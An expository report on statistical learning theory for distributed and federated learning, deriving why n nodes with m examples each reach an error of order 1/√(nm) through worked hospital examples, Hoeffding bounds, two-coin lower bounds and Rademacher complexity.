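# The generalisation gap in distributed learning: why n nodes with m examples each reach an error of order 1/√(nm)

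## What are the nodes trying to learn, and what is the generalisation gap?

Distributed learning trains a statistical model on data that several machines or organisations, called nodes, hold separately. The nodes usually exchange numbers about the model rather than their examples. When the data stay on people's phones or inside institutions, this is usually called federated learning. The goal is a model that performs well on new data, but the nodes can test it only on the data they have. The generalisation gap is the difference between the model's performance on the two.

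Suppose 100 hospitals each have the records of 1,000 past patients, and all fit the same kind of model to predict whether a patient will suffer kidney damage after heart surgery. Each hospital is a node and each record is an example, so there are n = 100 nodes with m = 1,000 examples each, or N = nm = 100,000 examples in total. The mathematics would be the same if the nodes were phones and the examples were typed sentences.

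Both versions exist. *Exploring the limits of localization* (Cao, Balczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained models for this task on 43,926 operations at 23 US hospitals, about 1,900 per hospital. It scored each model by its AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random patient who went on to have the injury above a random patient who did not. Models that each hospital trained alone scored 0.77, an average across these separately trained models scored 0.83, and one model trained on all the data scored 0.86. The comparison is a little rough because the first figure leaves out five hospitals that had too few cases to train a model alone. The gain from working together can be much smaller. *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025) compared shared with local models at 21 Brazilian hospitals. The average gain for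 logistic regression was only 0.0018, and across the methods tried, the substantial gains went to hospitals with fewer than 500 patients. On phones, the older of two training systems for Google's Gboard keyboard took in 8.5 million devices over 3,000 rounds (exchanges of models or gradients among the nodes) in 38 days, according to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026).

### Loss, risk and the gap

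Here a model is a list of numbers w, its parameters, such as the weights on age and blood pressure in a logistic regression. The loss ℓ(w, z) measures how badly the model w predicts a single example z. The population risk F(w) is the expected loss of w on a new example from the true distribution. We can't compute it because we don't know that distribution.

What node i can compute is its local empirical risk, the average loss of w on its own m examples:

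F̂ᵢ(w) = (1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(w, zᵢⱼ)

Here zᵢⱼ is the j-th example on node i. The pooled empirical risk F̂(w) is the average loss of w over all nm examples, and one line of algebra connects the two:

(1/n) Σᵢ F̂ᵢ(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ (1/m) Σⱼ ℓ(w, zᵢⱼ) = (1/nm) Σᵢ Σⱼ ℓ(w, zᵢⱼ) = F̂(w)

The pooled empirical risk is the average of the n local risks for any loss and any data, provided every node evaluates the same w and holds the same number of examples. If the nodes hold different numbers of examples, each local risk must be weighted by its node's share of the total, as Wichmann and colleagues do in their training objective.

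An empirical risk minimiser (ERM) is a model with the lowest empirical risk on a given dataset. The pooled ERM is ŵ, and the ERM that node i finds on its own data is ŵᵢ. Minimising F̂ is meant to make F low too. This requires the examples to resemble future ones, so the standard assumption is that they are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each is drawn separately from the same distribution, whichever node holds it.

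The generalisation gap of a model w is F(w) − F̂(w). If the model is chosen before seeing the data, the gap can be positive or negative but averages zero over repeated draws of the data. The ERM ŵ is chosen using the data, and its average gap can be positive but not negative. To prove this, let w⋆ be the model with the lowest population risk among those allowed. The ERM fits the sample at least as well as w⋆ does, so F̂(ŵ) ≤ F̂(w⋆). Averaged over draws of the data, F̂(w⋆) equals F(w⋆), and F(w⋆) ≤ F(ŵ) by the definition of w⋆. The ERM's average training risk is therefore at most its average population risk.

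Bach (2025), in *Learning Theory from First Principles*, uses "generalization error" to mean the population risk, while Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD*, use it to mean the generalisation gap.

A model can have a small gap and still perform poorly. Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.20 on its training data and 0.26 on new data, and another has 0.40 and 0.41. The second has a much smaller gap, but it is a much worse model because its loss on new data is higher. This matters in distributed learning because some conditions shrink the gap while making the fit to the training data worse. *Heterogeneity Matters even More in Distributed Learning* (2025) reports a smaller gap in experiments where the nodes' data differed, but notes that the empirical risk can rise by more than the gap falls.

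### Where the excess risk comes from

The quantity that does measure quality is the excess risk, F(w) − F(w⋆): how much worse a model does on new data than the best allowed model. (Bach measures against the best conceivable predictor instead, which adds an "approximation error" for the limits of the model class. More data cannot reduce that part; only a richer class of models can.)

Let w̃ be whatever model the training produces, ERM or not. Adding and subtracting the same two terms gives

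F(w̃) − F(w⋆) = [F(w̃) − F̂(w̃)] + [F̂(w̃) − F̂(w⋆)] + [F̂(w⋆) − F(w⋆)]

The opening bracket is the generalisation gap of the trained model. The closing one is the deviation at the best model, meaning the error the sample makes in grading w⋆. The bracket between them compares two models on the training data, and since no model has a lower empirical risk than ŵ, it can be no larger than F̂(w̃) − F̂(ŵ). That last difference is the optimisation error, the price of stopping before the minimum. Hence

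excess risk ≤ generalisation gap + optimisation error + deviation at the best model

Wang and colleagues use this split for networks in which each node exchanges models only with its neighbours. More data can shrink the gap and the deviation, as both arise from having a finite sample. The optimisation error falls with more computing and, when the data sit on many nodes, usually with more communication; more data will not help a training run that stops too soon. The deviation is the easiest of the three terms to handle, because w⋆ does not depend on the data and the deviation therefore averages to zero over draws of the sample. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) bounds the expected excess risk, so it needs to control only the other two.

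The rates at which these terms shrink are given as orders. A quantity is of order 1/m if it is at most C/m, where C stays the same as m grows but may be large and may depend on the loss or the number of parameters. An order therefore describes the effect of having twice or ten times the data, but not how big the error is to begin with. The claim to be explained appears in *FedPAQ* (Reisizadeh, Mokhtari and colleagues, 2019), which presents a training method for networks of phones and sensors. It states that, for convex losses, the error is of order 1/√(nm) when the nodes share or synchronise their solutions and 1/√m when each works alone. Here n is the number of nodes and m is the number of examples per node. Many others, including Wang and colleagues, swap the two letters, so it is worth checking which convention a paper uses before copying a formula.

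### The shape of the loss

Guarantees of this kind depend on how the loss changes with w. When w is a single parameter, plotting the loss on one fixed example against w gives a curve.

The loss is convex if the curve is bowl-shaped, meaning that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below the curve. A convex curve is at its lowest wherever it is flat.

A Lipschitz loss has a bounded slope. If the slope never exceeds L in size, moving the model w by a distance r changes the loss by at most Lr. A smooth loss has a slope that changes at a bounded rate, so it has no kinks. Strong convexity sets a minimum curvature. A loss is λ-strongly convex if, at distance r from any point, it lies at least λr²/2 above its tangent at that point. Such a loss has a single lowest point, with no long, nearly flat region around it where very different models have about the same loss.

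Common losses have different combinations of these properties. The absolute loss |w − z| is convex and Lipschitz, but it is not smooth because it has a kink at z, and not strongly convex because it is linear on either side. The squared loss ½(w − z)² is smooth and strongly convex, both with constant 1. Its slope w − z is unbounded, so it is not Lipschitz on the whole line, but it is Lipschitz if w and z are restricted to a bounded range. For bounded inputs, the logistic loss is convex, Lipschitz and smooth, but it is not strongly convex because its curvature approaches zero far from the origin. People often add a penalty (λ/2)w² to the training objective, which makes any convex loss λ-strongly convex.

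The same definitions apply to many parameters, with the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each parameter) replacing the slope. Linear models with a convex loss give convex problems, but neural networks generally do not.

### Three things a node can average

"Averaging over the nodes" can refer to three different operations.

The nodes can average their losses on the same model w. Each node reports one number, F̂ᵢ(w), and the average is exactly F̂(w) by the identity above. This measures the loss of w on all nm examples but does not produce a new model.

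The nodes can average gradients during training. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so if each node computes the gradient of F̂ᵢ at the current w, the mean of these gradients is the gradient of F̂. Gradient descent then takes the same steps as it would on a single machine with all the data and arrives at the same model. Each step requires one round of communication.

In one-shot averaging, each node instead trains to the end alone, and the nodes then average their finished models in a single round: w̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ ŵᵢ. For a linear predictor, this is equivalent to averaging the nodes' predictions.

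Averaging the nodes' finished models can give a different result from the pooled ERM, even in a toy problem. Let two nodes fit a line through the origin, y = wx, with loss ½(wx − y)². Node 1 holds the single point x = 1, y = 0, and node 2 holds x = 3, y = 3. Alone, node 1 finds w = 0 and node 2 finds w = 1, so the one-shot average is 0.5, while the pooled ERM is 0.9. The pooled empirical risk is 0.625 at the one-shot average, 0.25 at node 2's model and 0.225 at the ERM. Node 2's loss has nine times the curvature of node 1's because its x is three times as large, so its data constrain w more tightly. The pooled ERM weights the two solutions by curvature, whereas the one-shot average weights them equally.

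Two points are too few to generalise from, and the difference can fade with plenty of data. Rosenblatt and Nadler (2015), in *On the Optimality of Averaging in Distributed Statistical Learning*, prove that one-shot averaging is, to leading order, as accurate as pooled training under standard conditions when every node has many examples per parameter. But averaging reduces only the errors that vary from node to node (variance), not the error that all nodes share (bias). Shamir, Srebro and Zhang (2013), in *Communication Efficient Distributed Optimization using an Approximate Newton-type Method*, construct a one-dimensional, strongly convex problem where the error of one-shot averaging is of the same order as that of a single machine, however many machines are used.

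Much practical training lies between the extremes. In FedPAQ, for instance, the nodes take several steps alone, average their models, and repeat. The effect of the number of rounds depends on the task. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) reports that, for models trained across three institutions, the mean AUC rose from 0.767 with one round of averaging to 0.779 with five, and was 0.781 with both ten and fifty.

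### A running example: estimating a mean

The learning problem can be worked out completely when each example z and the model w are vectors of the same length and the loss is ½‖w − z‖², half the squared distance between them. For example, if each z is the number of days a patient spent in hospital, the best w is the number with the smallest average squared distance to a new patient's stay.

The gradient of F̂ᵢ is w − z̄ᵢ, where z̄ᵢ is the mean of node i's examples. It is zero at w = z̄ᵢ, so each local ERM is the local sample mean. Likewise, the pooled ERM is z̄, the mean of all nm examples. Since z̄ is the average of the z̄ᵢ, one-shot averaging returns exactly the pooled ERM. Every F̂ᵢ has the same curvature here, so the trouble in the line-fitting problem cannot arise.

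The population risk has a simple form too. If μ is the true mean and σ² = E‖z − μ‖² the true variance, expanding the square gives

F(w) = ½‖w − μ‖² + ½σ²

The best model is μ, its risk is ½σ², and the excess risk of any w is ½‖w − μ‖².

Suppose two nodes hold three stays each: 2, 4 and 6 days on one, and 5, 7 and 9 on the other. The local means are 4 and 7, and both their average and the mean of all six numbers are 5.5. Suppose the true mean is μ = 5 and the true variance is σ² = 8. The pooled empirical risk at 5.5 is 2.46 and the population risk is 4.125, so the generalisation gap is 1.67, while the excess risk is only 0.125.

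The difference comes from the other two terms in the split of the excess risk. The deviation at the best model is 2.58 − 4 = −1.42, and the middle bracket, 2.46 − 2.58, is −0.125. Adding these to the gap of 1.67 gives the excess risk of 0.125. The six stays happen to be less spread out than the true distribution, which makes every w look better than it is by nearly the same amount. This shared error inflates the gap but doesn't change which w is best. The quality of the answer depends on the distance between the sample mean and the true mean.

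## Why does an average over nm examples miss the truth by about 1/√(nm)?

How far a sample mean usually lands from the true mean follows from a short calculation. It applies directly to a model w that someone fixed before seeing the data, such as a risk score that the hospitals took from a textbook. The loss of w on each example is then a random number, and the pooled empirical risk F̂(w) is the mean of N = nm such numbers. (A model chosen from the data needs more care, because the choice ties the losses together. That is the subject of the next section.)

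### The variance of an average

Number the examples from 1 to N and let Xₖ = ℓ(w, zₖ) be the loss on example k. Every Xₖ has mean F(w). Let σ² be its variance; in the hospital-stay example σ² was the variance of the stays themselves, but from here on it is the variance of the loss. The error on one example is Yₖ = Xₖ − F(w), which has mean zero and mean square σ², and

F̂(w) − F(w) = (1/N) Σₖ Yₖ

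This error averages zero over draws of the data, so the variance of F̂(w) is the mean of its square:

Var F̂(w) = (1/N²) [ Σₖ E(Yₖ²) + Σₖ≠ₗ E(YₖYₗ) ]

The N squares contribute σ² each. The N(N − 1) cross terms contribute nothing, because if examples k and l are independent, then E(YₖYₗ) = E(Yₖ)·E(Yₗ) = 0. This is the only step that needs independence. The variance of the average is therefore Nσ²/N² = σ²/N, and its standard deviation is σ/√N. The errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only as √N, and dividing by N gives an average error of order 1/√N.

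The result can fail completely without independence. If all N records were copies of one patient's record, every cross term would equal σ², the bracket would equal N²σ², and the variance of the average would stay at σ² for any N.

Suppose the textbook score misclassifies 20% of patients, and the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Then σ² = 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and σ = 0.4. On one hospital's 1,000 records, the standard deviation of the measured error rate is 0.4/√1,000, about 0.013, so the hospital will typically measure a rate between 18.7% and 21.3%. On the 100,000 records of all 100 hospitals, the standard deviation is about 0.0013, and the typical range narrows to 19.9% to 20.1%.

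The formula also explains the gap in the example of the six hospital stays, where the best model's empirical risk was 1.42 below its population risk. If stays followed a normal distribution with variance 8, the loss ½(z − 5)² would have a standard deviation of about 5.7. The average of six such losses would have a standard deviation of about 2.3, so a gap of 1.42 is ordinary.

### The same result in two stages

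In practice each node averages its own losses, and then someone averages the n results. The local empirical risk F̂ᵢ(w) is a mean of m independent losses, so its variance is σ²/m. The n local risks are independent of one another if the nodes' data are, and averaging them divides the variance by n again:

Var F̂(w) = (σ²/m)/n = σ²/(nm)

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, read the rate this way too: 1/√m is the effective standard deviation of one machine, and 1/√n is the effect of averaging over machines. (They use the letters the other way round.)

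So the error depends on n and m only through their product. Ten nodes with 10,000 examples each estimate a fixed model's true loss as precisely as 1,000 nodes with 100 each.

If the nodes hold different numbers of examples, the variance is still σ²/N provided that each local risk is weighted by its node's share of the data. A plain average has a higher variance because it gives the noisier risks from small nodes the same weight as those from large nodes. For example, if one hospital has 100 records and another has 1,900, the plain average of their local risks has variance (σ²/4)(1/100 + 1/1,900) = σ²/380. It is only as precise as an average over 380 pooled records, although the hospitals hold 2,000 between them.

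### From a typical error to a guarantee

A standard deviation describes the typical miss. A guarantee has to bound the chance of a large one, and for bounded losses the usual tool is Hoeffding's inequality. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* states it for a sum of independent variables, each with its own range. If every loss lies in [0, 1], it becomes

P( |F̂(w) − F(w)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nt²)

The proof takes four steps.

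1. Pick a number λ > 0. The average error is at least t exactly when exp(λ Σₖ Yₖ) is at least exp(λNt). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c. The chance of an overshoot is therefore at most E exp(λ Σₖ Yₖ) / exp(λNt).
2. Because the examples are independent, the mean of the product exp(λY₁)·exp(λY₂)⋯ is the product of the means.
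3. Each of those means is at most exp(λ²/8). Duchi, in *Introductory Lectures on Stochastic Optimization*, derives this from the fact that a variable in [0, 1] has variance at most ¼, since it is never further than ½ from the midpoint.
4. The bound is now exp(N(λ²/8 − λt)). It is smallest at λ = 4t, where it equals exp(−2Nt²). Undershoots obey the same bound, which gives the factor 2.

To get an error margin, set the right-hand side equal to the failure probability δ that one is willing to accept, and solve for t:

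t = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

At 95% confidence δ is 0.05 and t is about 1.36/√N. With 1,000 examples per node:

| Nodes | Examples in total | Error margin at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 0.021 |
| 25 | 25,000 | 0.0086 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 0.0043 |
| 400 | 400,000 | 0.0021 |

Using n nodes instead of one divides the margin of error by √n, so halving it takes four times as many nodes or four times as many examples on each. Going from 1 node to 4 cuts the margin by 0.021, while going from 100 to 400 cuts it by only 0.002.

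Raising the confidence takes much less extra data than shrinking the margin, because δ appears only inside a logarithm. Going from 95% to 99.9% confidence widens the single hospital's margin from 0.043 to 0.062. Making the margin ten times smaller at the same confidence takes 100 times the data.

The inequality is somewhat conservative. For a loss that is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the noisiest case, the normal approximation gives a margin of 0.031 for 1,000 examples, while the inequality gives 0.043. The inequality is much looser for a model that is almost always right, because it ignores the variance. According to Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, Hoeffding's 1963 bounds were not improved until 1995, when Talagrand inserted missing factors in two of them. None of this changes how the margin depends on N in the noisy case.

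### Two coins that are hard to tell apart

Could some cleverer use of the same nm examples beat the plain average? In general it can't, and the argument needs only two coins.

Suppose that the loss of a fixed model is 0 or 1 and that its population risk is either ½ + ε or ½ − ε. The loss on each example is then the toss of a coin with one of these two biases. Any method that estimates the risk to within less than ε also identifies the coin, so estimating the risk takes at least as many examples as identifying the coin takes tosses.

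With enough tosses, counting heads reliably identifies the coin. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the majority outcome after N tosses indicates the wrong coin with probability at most exp(−2Nε²). This bound falls to 5% at N ≈ 1.5/ε², which is about 15,000 tosses for biases of 0.51 and 0.49 (ε = 0.01).

To show that every other rule also needs on the order of 1/ε² tosses, let P and Q be the distributions of the whole sequence of N tosses under the two coins. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P, Q) is the average of ln(P/Q) over sequences drawn from P, a measure of how strongly data from P favour P over Q. Three facts about it are enough:

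- For independent tosses the divergences add up.
- For one toss of these coins the divergence is 2ε·ln((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)), which is about 8ε² when ε is small.
- Pinsker's inequality: for any event A, 2(P(A) − Q(A))² ≤ KL(P, Q).

Let A be the event that the rule answers "½ + ε". The three facts together imply that |P(A) − Q(A)| is at most about 2ε√N. A rule that is right 95% of the time on either coin must have P(A) ≥ 0.95 and Q(A) ≤ 0.05, a difference of at least 0.9. So N has to be at least about 0.2/ε², or some 2,000 tosses for biases of 0.51 and 0.49. The argument doesn't depend on how the rule works, so it holds for every rule. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) gives a short version of the argument for a fair coin against one of bias (1 + ε)/2, where being right 99% of the time takes more than 1/(4ε²) tosses.

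A rule that can stop early, once the tosses give enough evidence, faces the same limit. A bound in *Flickering Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) implies that such a rule needs at least 0.25/ε² tosses on average to tell the coins ½ + ε and ½ − ε apart with a 5% error probability. The number of tosses needed therefore grows as 1/ε² whatever the method, so N tosses can't reliably resolve a difference much smaller than 1/√N.

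The 1/√(nm) rate depends on the coins being nearly fair. Carmon, Livni and Yehudayoff (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of ERMs in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, point out that it takes only about 1/ε tosses to tell a coin that lands heads with probability ε from one that does so with probability 2ε. A coin that almost always lands tails has little variance, so a few extra heads stand out.

### From coins to learning

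So far the bound applies only to evaluating a fixed model. Duchi extends it to learning a model, using a loss that is linear in a single parameter. In this report's notation, the parameter w lies between −R and R, each example z is +1 or −1, and the loss is ℓ(w, z) = −Lzw. This loss is convex, and its slope in w is at most L in absolute value.

If z = +1 has probability ½ + ε, the population risk is −2εLw and the best model is w = R. If the probability is ½ − ε, the risk is +2εLw and the best model is w = −R. A model w has excess risk 2εL(R − w) in the first case and 2εL(R + w) in the second. These add up to 4εLR, so no w has an excess risk below 2εLR on both problems. Getting below 2εLR requires a positive w in the first case and a negative w in the second. If the trained model achieves this, we can therefore tell from its sign which coin produced the data.

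It remains to choose ε. If the coins are far apart, the learner can identify them. If they are too close, a wrong answer costs almost nothing. Duchi sets ε = 1/(2√(6N)), at which any rule errs at least a quarter of the time, averaged over the two coins. The expected excess risk on at least one of the problems is then at least ¼ × 2εLR, which is

LR / (4√6·√N) ≈ 0.1·LR/√N

Stochastic gradient descent, which takes steps along the gradients of single examples, guarantees LR/√N on the same class of problems, so the best possible guarantee is known to within a factor of 10.

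The bound holds however much the nodes communicate, because one machine with all the data could simulate any exchange of messages among them. No distributed method can therefore guarantee an error below 0.1·LR/√(nm) on all such problems. A node that works alone has only its own m examples, so its limit is 0.1·LR/√m. With LR = 1, m = 1,000 and n = 100, the limit is about 0.0003 for the nodes together and 0.003 for a node alone.

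Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues (2010), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization*, credit Nemirovski and Yudin with the original 1/√N lower bound and extend it to d parameters, with one coin for each. If each example is a toss of one of the d coins, each coin gets about N/d tosses, and the error is of order √(d/N) when the parameters range over a box. When the parameters range over a ball of fixed radius, the factor d disappears. The paper also shows that knowing second and higher derivatives of the loss doesn't improve the worst case.

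*Logistic Regression* (Hazan, Koren and Levy, 2014) shows that a result similar to the one for a linear loss holds for the logistic loss, even though the logistic loss is smooth and curved everywhere. The paper places the two problems far from the bend, where the logistic loss is almost a straight line. With at least two parameters, inputs of length at most 1 and a parameter vector of length at most D, the excess risk is at least of order √(D/N) unless N is exponentially large in D. With a single parameter, the rate improves to N^(−2/3).

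All these lower bounds concern the worst case, and Duchi acknowledges the criticism that this is too pessimistic. The biases of the hard pair of coins get closer as N grows, from about 0.506 and 0.494 at 1,000 examples to 0.5006 and 0.4994 at 100,000. If the biases are instead fixed at 0.6 and 0.4, a majority count over a single node's 1,000 examples picks the wrong coin with a probability of at most two in a billion.

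## Does the rate survive when the model is chosen from the same data?

Averaging nm losses gives an error of about σ/√(nm) only for a model chosen before seeing the data. Training compares many models on the data and keeps the one with the lowest loss. A model can have a low loss on a sample because it is good or because it happens to fit those particular examples, and picking the lowest loss selects for both.

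A useless rule can score well by luck if it is the best of many tested on the same data. Suppose half of a hospital's patients suffer the injury, and the hospital tests 1,000 rules that each predict by tossing a coin for every patient. In the long run, every rule is wrong for 50% of patients. On 1,000 records, the standard deviation of a rule's measured error rate is 0.016, and the luckiest of the 1,000 rules typically lands about 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so it appears to be wrong for only 45% of patients. On the 100,000 records of all 100 hospitals, the luckiest rule would appear to be wrong for 49.5%.

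The variance calculation breaks down because ŵ depends on every example. The errors Yₖ = ℓ(ŵ, zₖ) − F(ŵ) are no longer independent, and training has pushed all of them downwards, so the cross terms E(YₖYₗ) don't vanish. Averaging doesn't help at all in the extreme case of a lookup table that returns the recorded outcome for every patient in the data and tosses a coin for anyone else. Its empirical risk is zero however large N is, but its population risk is that of a coin toss. Whether the rate survives depends on how much freedom training has in choosing a model.

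### Choosing from a finite list

Suppose the nodes choose among M models that they wrote down before looking at the data. For losses in [0, 1], Hoeffding's inequality holds for each model separately. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound), so the chance that any of the M models is off by t or more is at most 2M exp(−2Nt²). Solving for the margin as before gives

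t = √( ln(2M/δ) / (2N) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, this margin holds for all M models at once, and hence also for the one that the nodes pick. The excess risk of the ERM is then at most 2t, because

F(ŵ) ≤ F̂(ŵ) + t ≤ F̂(w⋆) + t ≤ F(w⋆) + 2t

The middle step holds because ŵ has the lowest empirical risk on the list.

When the model is chosen from M candidates using the same data, the margin grows only as √(ln M). At 95% confidence and with 1,000 records, it is 0.043 for one model, 0.073 for 1,000 models and 0.094 for a million. With 100,000 records each of these margins is ten times smaller, so the factor 1/√n remains. The nodes can also find the pooled ERM in a single round, by averaging their local risks for each of the M models.

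### From a list to a continuum

A logistic regression has infinitely many possible weight vectors, and ln M is then infinite. What we need to control is the largest gap over all allowed models,

sup_w |F(w) − F̂(w)|

where "sup" (supremum) means the maximum, or the limit of ever larger values if there is no maximum. If this quantity shrinks to zero as N grows, we have uniform convergence. The ERM, and any other model the training might return, then has a small gap.

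One way to get there is to reduce the continuum to a list. Let w have d parameters and length at most B, and let the loss have slope at most L. Choose a set of grid models such that every allowed model lies within distance r of one of them. A volume argument shows that (1 + 2B/r)^d grid models are enough: if we add grid points only while they are more than r apart, balls of radius r/2 around them don't overlap, and all of them fit in a ball of radius B + r/2. Moving from a model to the nearest grid point changes F and F̂ by at most Lr each. With r = B/√N this costs only 2LB/√N, and the union bound over the grid has ln M = d·ln(1 + 2√N). The largest gap is therefore of order

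LB·√( d·ln N / N )

The loss can have a large part that is the same for every w, such as ℓ(0, z). The calculation subtracts this part because it doesn't affect the choice of model. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues prove a bound of this kind in *Stochastic Convex Optimization*.

The bound still shrinks as 1/√N, up to a logarithm, but it now has a factor √d. With d = 1,000 parameters and one hospital's 1,000 records, √(d/N) is 1, and the bound is useless. The grid argument treats every grid point as a separate chance of a misleadingly low training error, although neighbouring models have nearly the same losses and so tend to have misleading training errors together. For the most common kind of model, a better argument removes d from the bound.

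### Linear predictors: a bound without the dimension

A linear predictor computes the score w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … from the inputs x, and the loss compares this score with the outcome y. Logistic and linear regression both work this way. Suppose that

- the weights have length at most B,
- the inputs have length at most X,
- the loss is convex in the score, with slope at most G.

The slope of the loss in w is then at most L = GX. Let Δ be the largest value of F(w) − F̂(w) over all allowed w. The classical proof bounds Δ in four steps, which Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) set out for general classes of models in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*.

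1. *Δ is close to its mean.* If the loss has a range of width c, replacing one example changes every F̂(w) by at most c/N, and so changes Δ by at most c/N. McDiarmid's inequality extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function that no single example can change much. It implies that Δ exceeds its mean by more than c√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)) with probability at most δ.
2. *Replace the population by a second sample.* Imagine N further examples z′₁, …, z′_N from the same distribution. For a fixed w, F(w) is the mean of the average loss on these. The maximum of a mean is at most the mean of the maximum, so E Δ is at most the mean of sup_w (1/N) Σₖ [ℓ(w, z′ₖ) − ℓ(w, zₖ)].
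3. *Insert random signs.* Since zₖ and z′ₖ come from the same distribution, swapping them changes nothing on average, and a swap only flips the sign of the k-th bracket. We can therefore multiply each bracket by an independent random sign σₖ, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance, without changing the mean.
4. *Split the two samples.* The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, and the two halves have the same distribution. Hence

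E Δ ≤ 2·E sup_w (1/N) Σₖ σₖ ℓ(w, zₖ)

The expectation on the right, without the 2, is the Rademacher complexity of the losses. It measures how well the losses of the best-suited model correlate with random signs. For a single fixed model it is zero, because the signs cancel on average. If the class is so rich that every pattern of 0 and 1 losses on the sample is produced by some model, the complexity is ½, because the best-suited model has loss 1 exactly where the sign is +1. The bound on E Δ is then 1, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. Bartlett and Mendelson include the factor 2 in the definition and take absolute values, so their formulas differ from these by constants. They also prove that one sample and one draw of the signs are enough to estimate the complexity accurately, although computing the estimate requires solving an optimisation problem over all the models.

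The next step, called contraction, removes the loss function. Write the loss on example k as φₖ(w·xₖ), where φₖ has slope at most G. Fix all the signs except σ₁ and collect the other terms in A(w). Averaging over the two values of σ₁ gives

½ sup_w [A(w) + φ₁(w·x₁)] + ½ sup_v [A(v) − φ₁(v·x₁)] = ½ sup_{w,v} [A(w) + A(v) + φ₁(w·x₁) − φ₁(v·x₁)]

The difference of the two losses is at most G|w·x₁ − v·x₁|. Swapping w and v leaves A(w) + A(v) unchanged, so we can drop the absolute value bars without changing the supremum. The result is the same as if we had replaced φ₁(w·x₁) with the linear function G·(w·x₁). Repeating this for the other examples replaces every loss with G times the score. Bartlett and Mendelson credit the inequality to Ledoux and Talagrand.

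What remains is a short calculation for linear functions:

E sup_{‖w‖≤B} (1/N) Σₖ σₖ w·xₖ = (B/N)·E‖Σₖ σₖxₖ‖ ≤ (B/N)·√( E‖Σₖ σₖxₖ‖² ) = (B/N)·√( Σₖ ‖xₖ‖² ) ≤ BX/√N

The supremum over w is attained by the vector of length B in the direction of Σₖ σₖxₖ, which gives the first equality. The next inequality holds because a mean is never larger than the root of the mean square. When we expand the square, the cross terms σₖσₗ xₖ·xₗ average to zero because the signs are independent, which is the same cancellation that gave the variance of an average. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound.

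With N = nm, the pieces combine as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, every w of length at most B satisfies

F(w) ≤ F̂(w) + 2GBX/√(nm) + c·√( ln(1/δ) / (2nm) )

For the ERM, the optimisation error is zero and the deviation at the best model averages to zero, so the expected excess risk is at most E Δ:

E F(ŵ) − F(w⋆) ≤ 2GBX/√(nm) = 2LB/√(nm)

A node that trains alone has the same bound with m in place of nm, which makes it √n times larger. The two-coin problem uses the loss of a linear predictor, and no method can guarantee an error below about 0.1·LB/√(nm) on it. The upper and lower bounds therefore apply to the same class of problems, and they differ by a factor of about 20.

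For example, if a logistic regression has inputs of length at most 1 and weights of length at most 5, the bound on the expected excess risk is 10/√N, where N is the total number of records, because the logistic loss has slope at most 1. The bound is 0.32 for one hospital with 1,000 records and 0.032 for 100 such hospitals together. A model that gives every patient a 50% risk has a loss of 0.69, so even the single hospital's bound is somewhat informative.

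The bound on the gap between population risk and pooled empirical risk holds for every allowed w at once, so it still applies if the nodes stop before reaching the exact ERM. It also covers the one-shot average of the local models, since an average of vectors of length at most B also has length at most B. In both cases, the model's optimisation error still adds to its excess risk.

These steps don't use convexity, which matters for finding the ERM but not for its gap. Bartlett and Mendelson apply the same tools to decision trees and two-layer neural networks. If the absolute values of the weights into each unit in such a network sum to at most a fixed number, the gap again falls as 1/√N and depends on the number of inputs k only through √(ln k).

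### Losses that are not linear in the parameters

The contraction step requires the loss to depend on w only through one number, the score w·x. Not all convex problems have this form. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example that fits hospital records. Each patient has had some of d laboratory tests, and the task is to find a typical profile w. The loss is the distance between w and the patient's results, counting only the tests the patient had, and it is convex with slope at most 1.

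Now suppose that every result is 0 and that each patient has each test with probability ½. The best profile is w = 0, with a loss of 0. With 10 patients and 1,024 tests, the chance that nobody had a given test is 1/1,024, and the chance of at least one such test is 63%. A profile with the value 1 on that test and 0 elsewhere has zero loss on all 10 patients, so it is an ERM. But half of all new patients will have the test, so its population risk is ½.

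With N patients, the example needs 2^N tests. *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Feldman, 2016) gives a construction that needs only about 6N parameters. It uses the fact that a d-dimensional space contains at least 2^(d/6) directions that are all at least 60 degrees apart. Each data point contains a random half of these directions, and its loss at w is the larger of ½ and the largest v·w over the directions v it contains. This loss is convex and has slope at most 1 because it is the maximum of a constant and linear functions with slope at most 1.

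At the model w = v, the loss is 1 if the example contains v and ½ if it doesn't. Each example contains each of the 2^(d/6) directions independently with probability ½, while the model has only d parameters. If N is at most d/6, with probability above ½ there is a direction that no example contains. The model pointing in that direction has an empirical risk of ½, the lowest possible, and a population risk of ¾.

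With more examples, every direction appears in the sample, but some appear less often than expected. Among 2^(d/6) directions, the largest shortfall in frequency is about √(d/N), by the same reasoning as for the luckiest of the 1,000 useless rules. Uniform convergence therefore can't be faster than order √(d/N) on this problem, so the bound from the grid argument is tight up to logarithmic factors.

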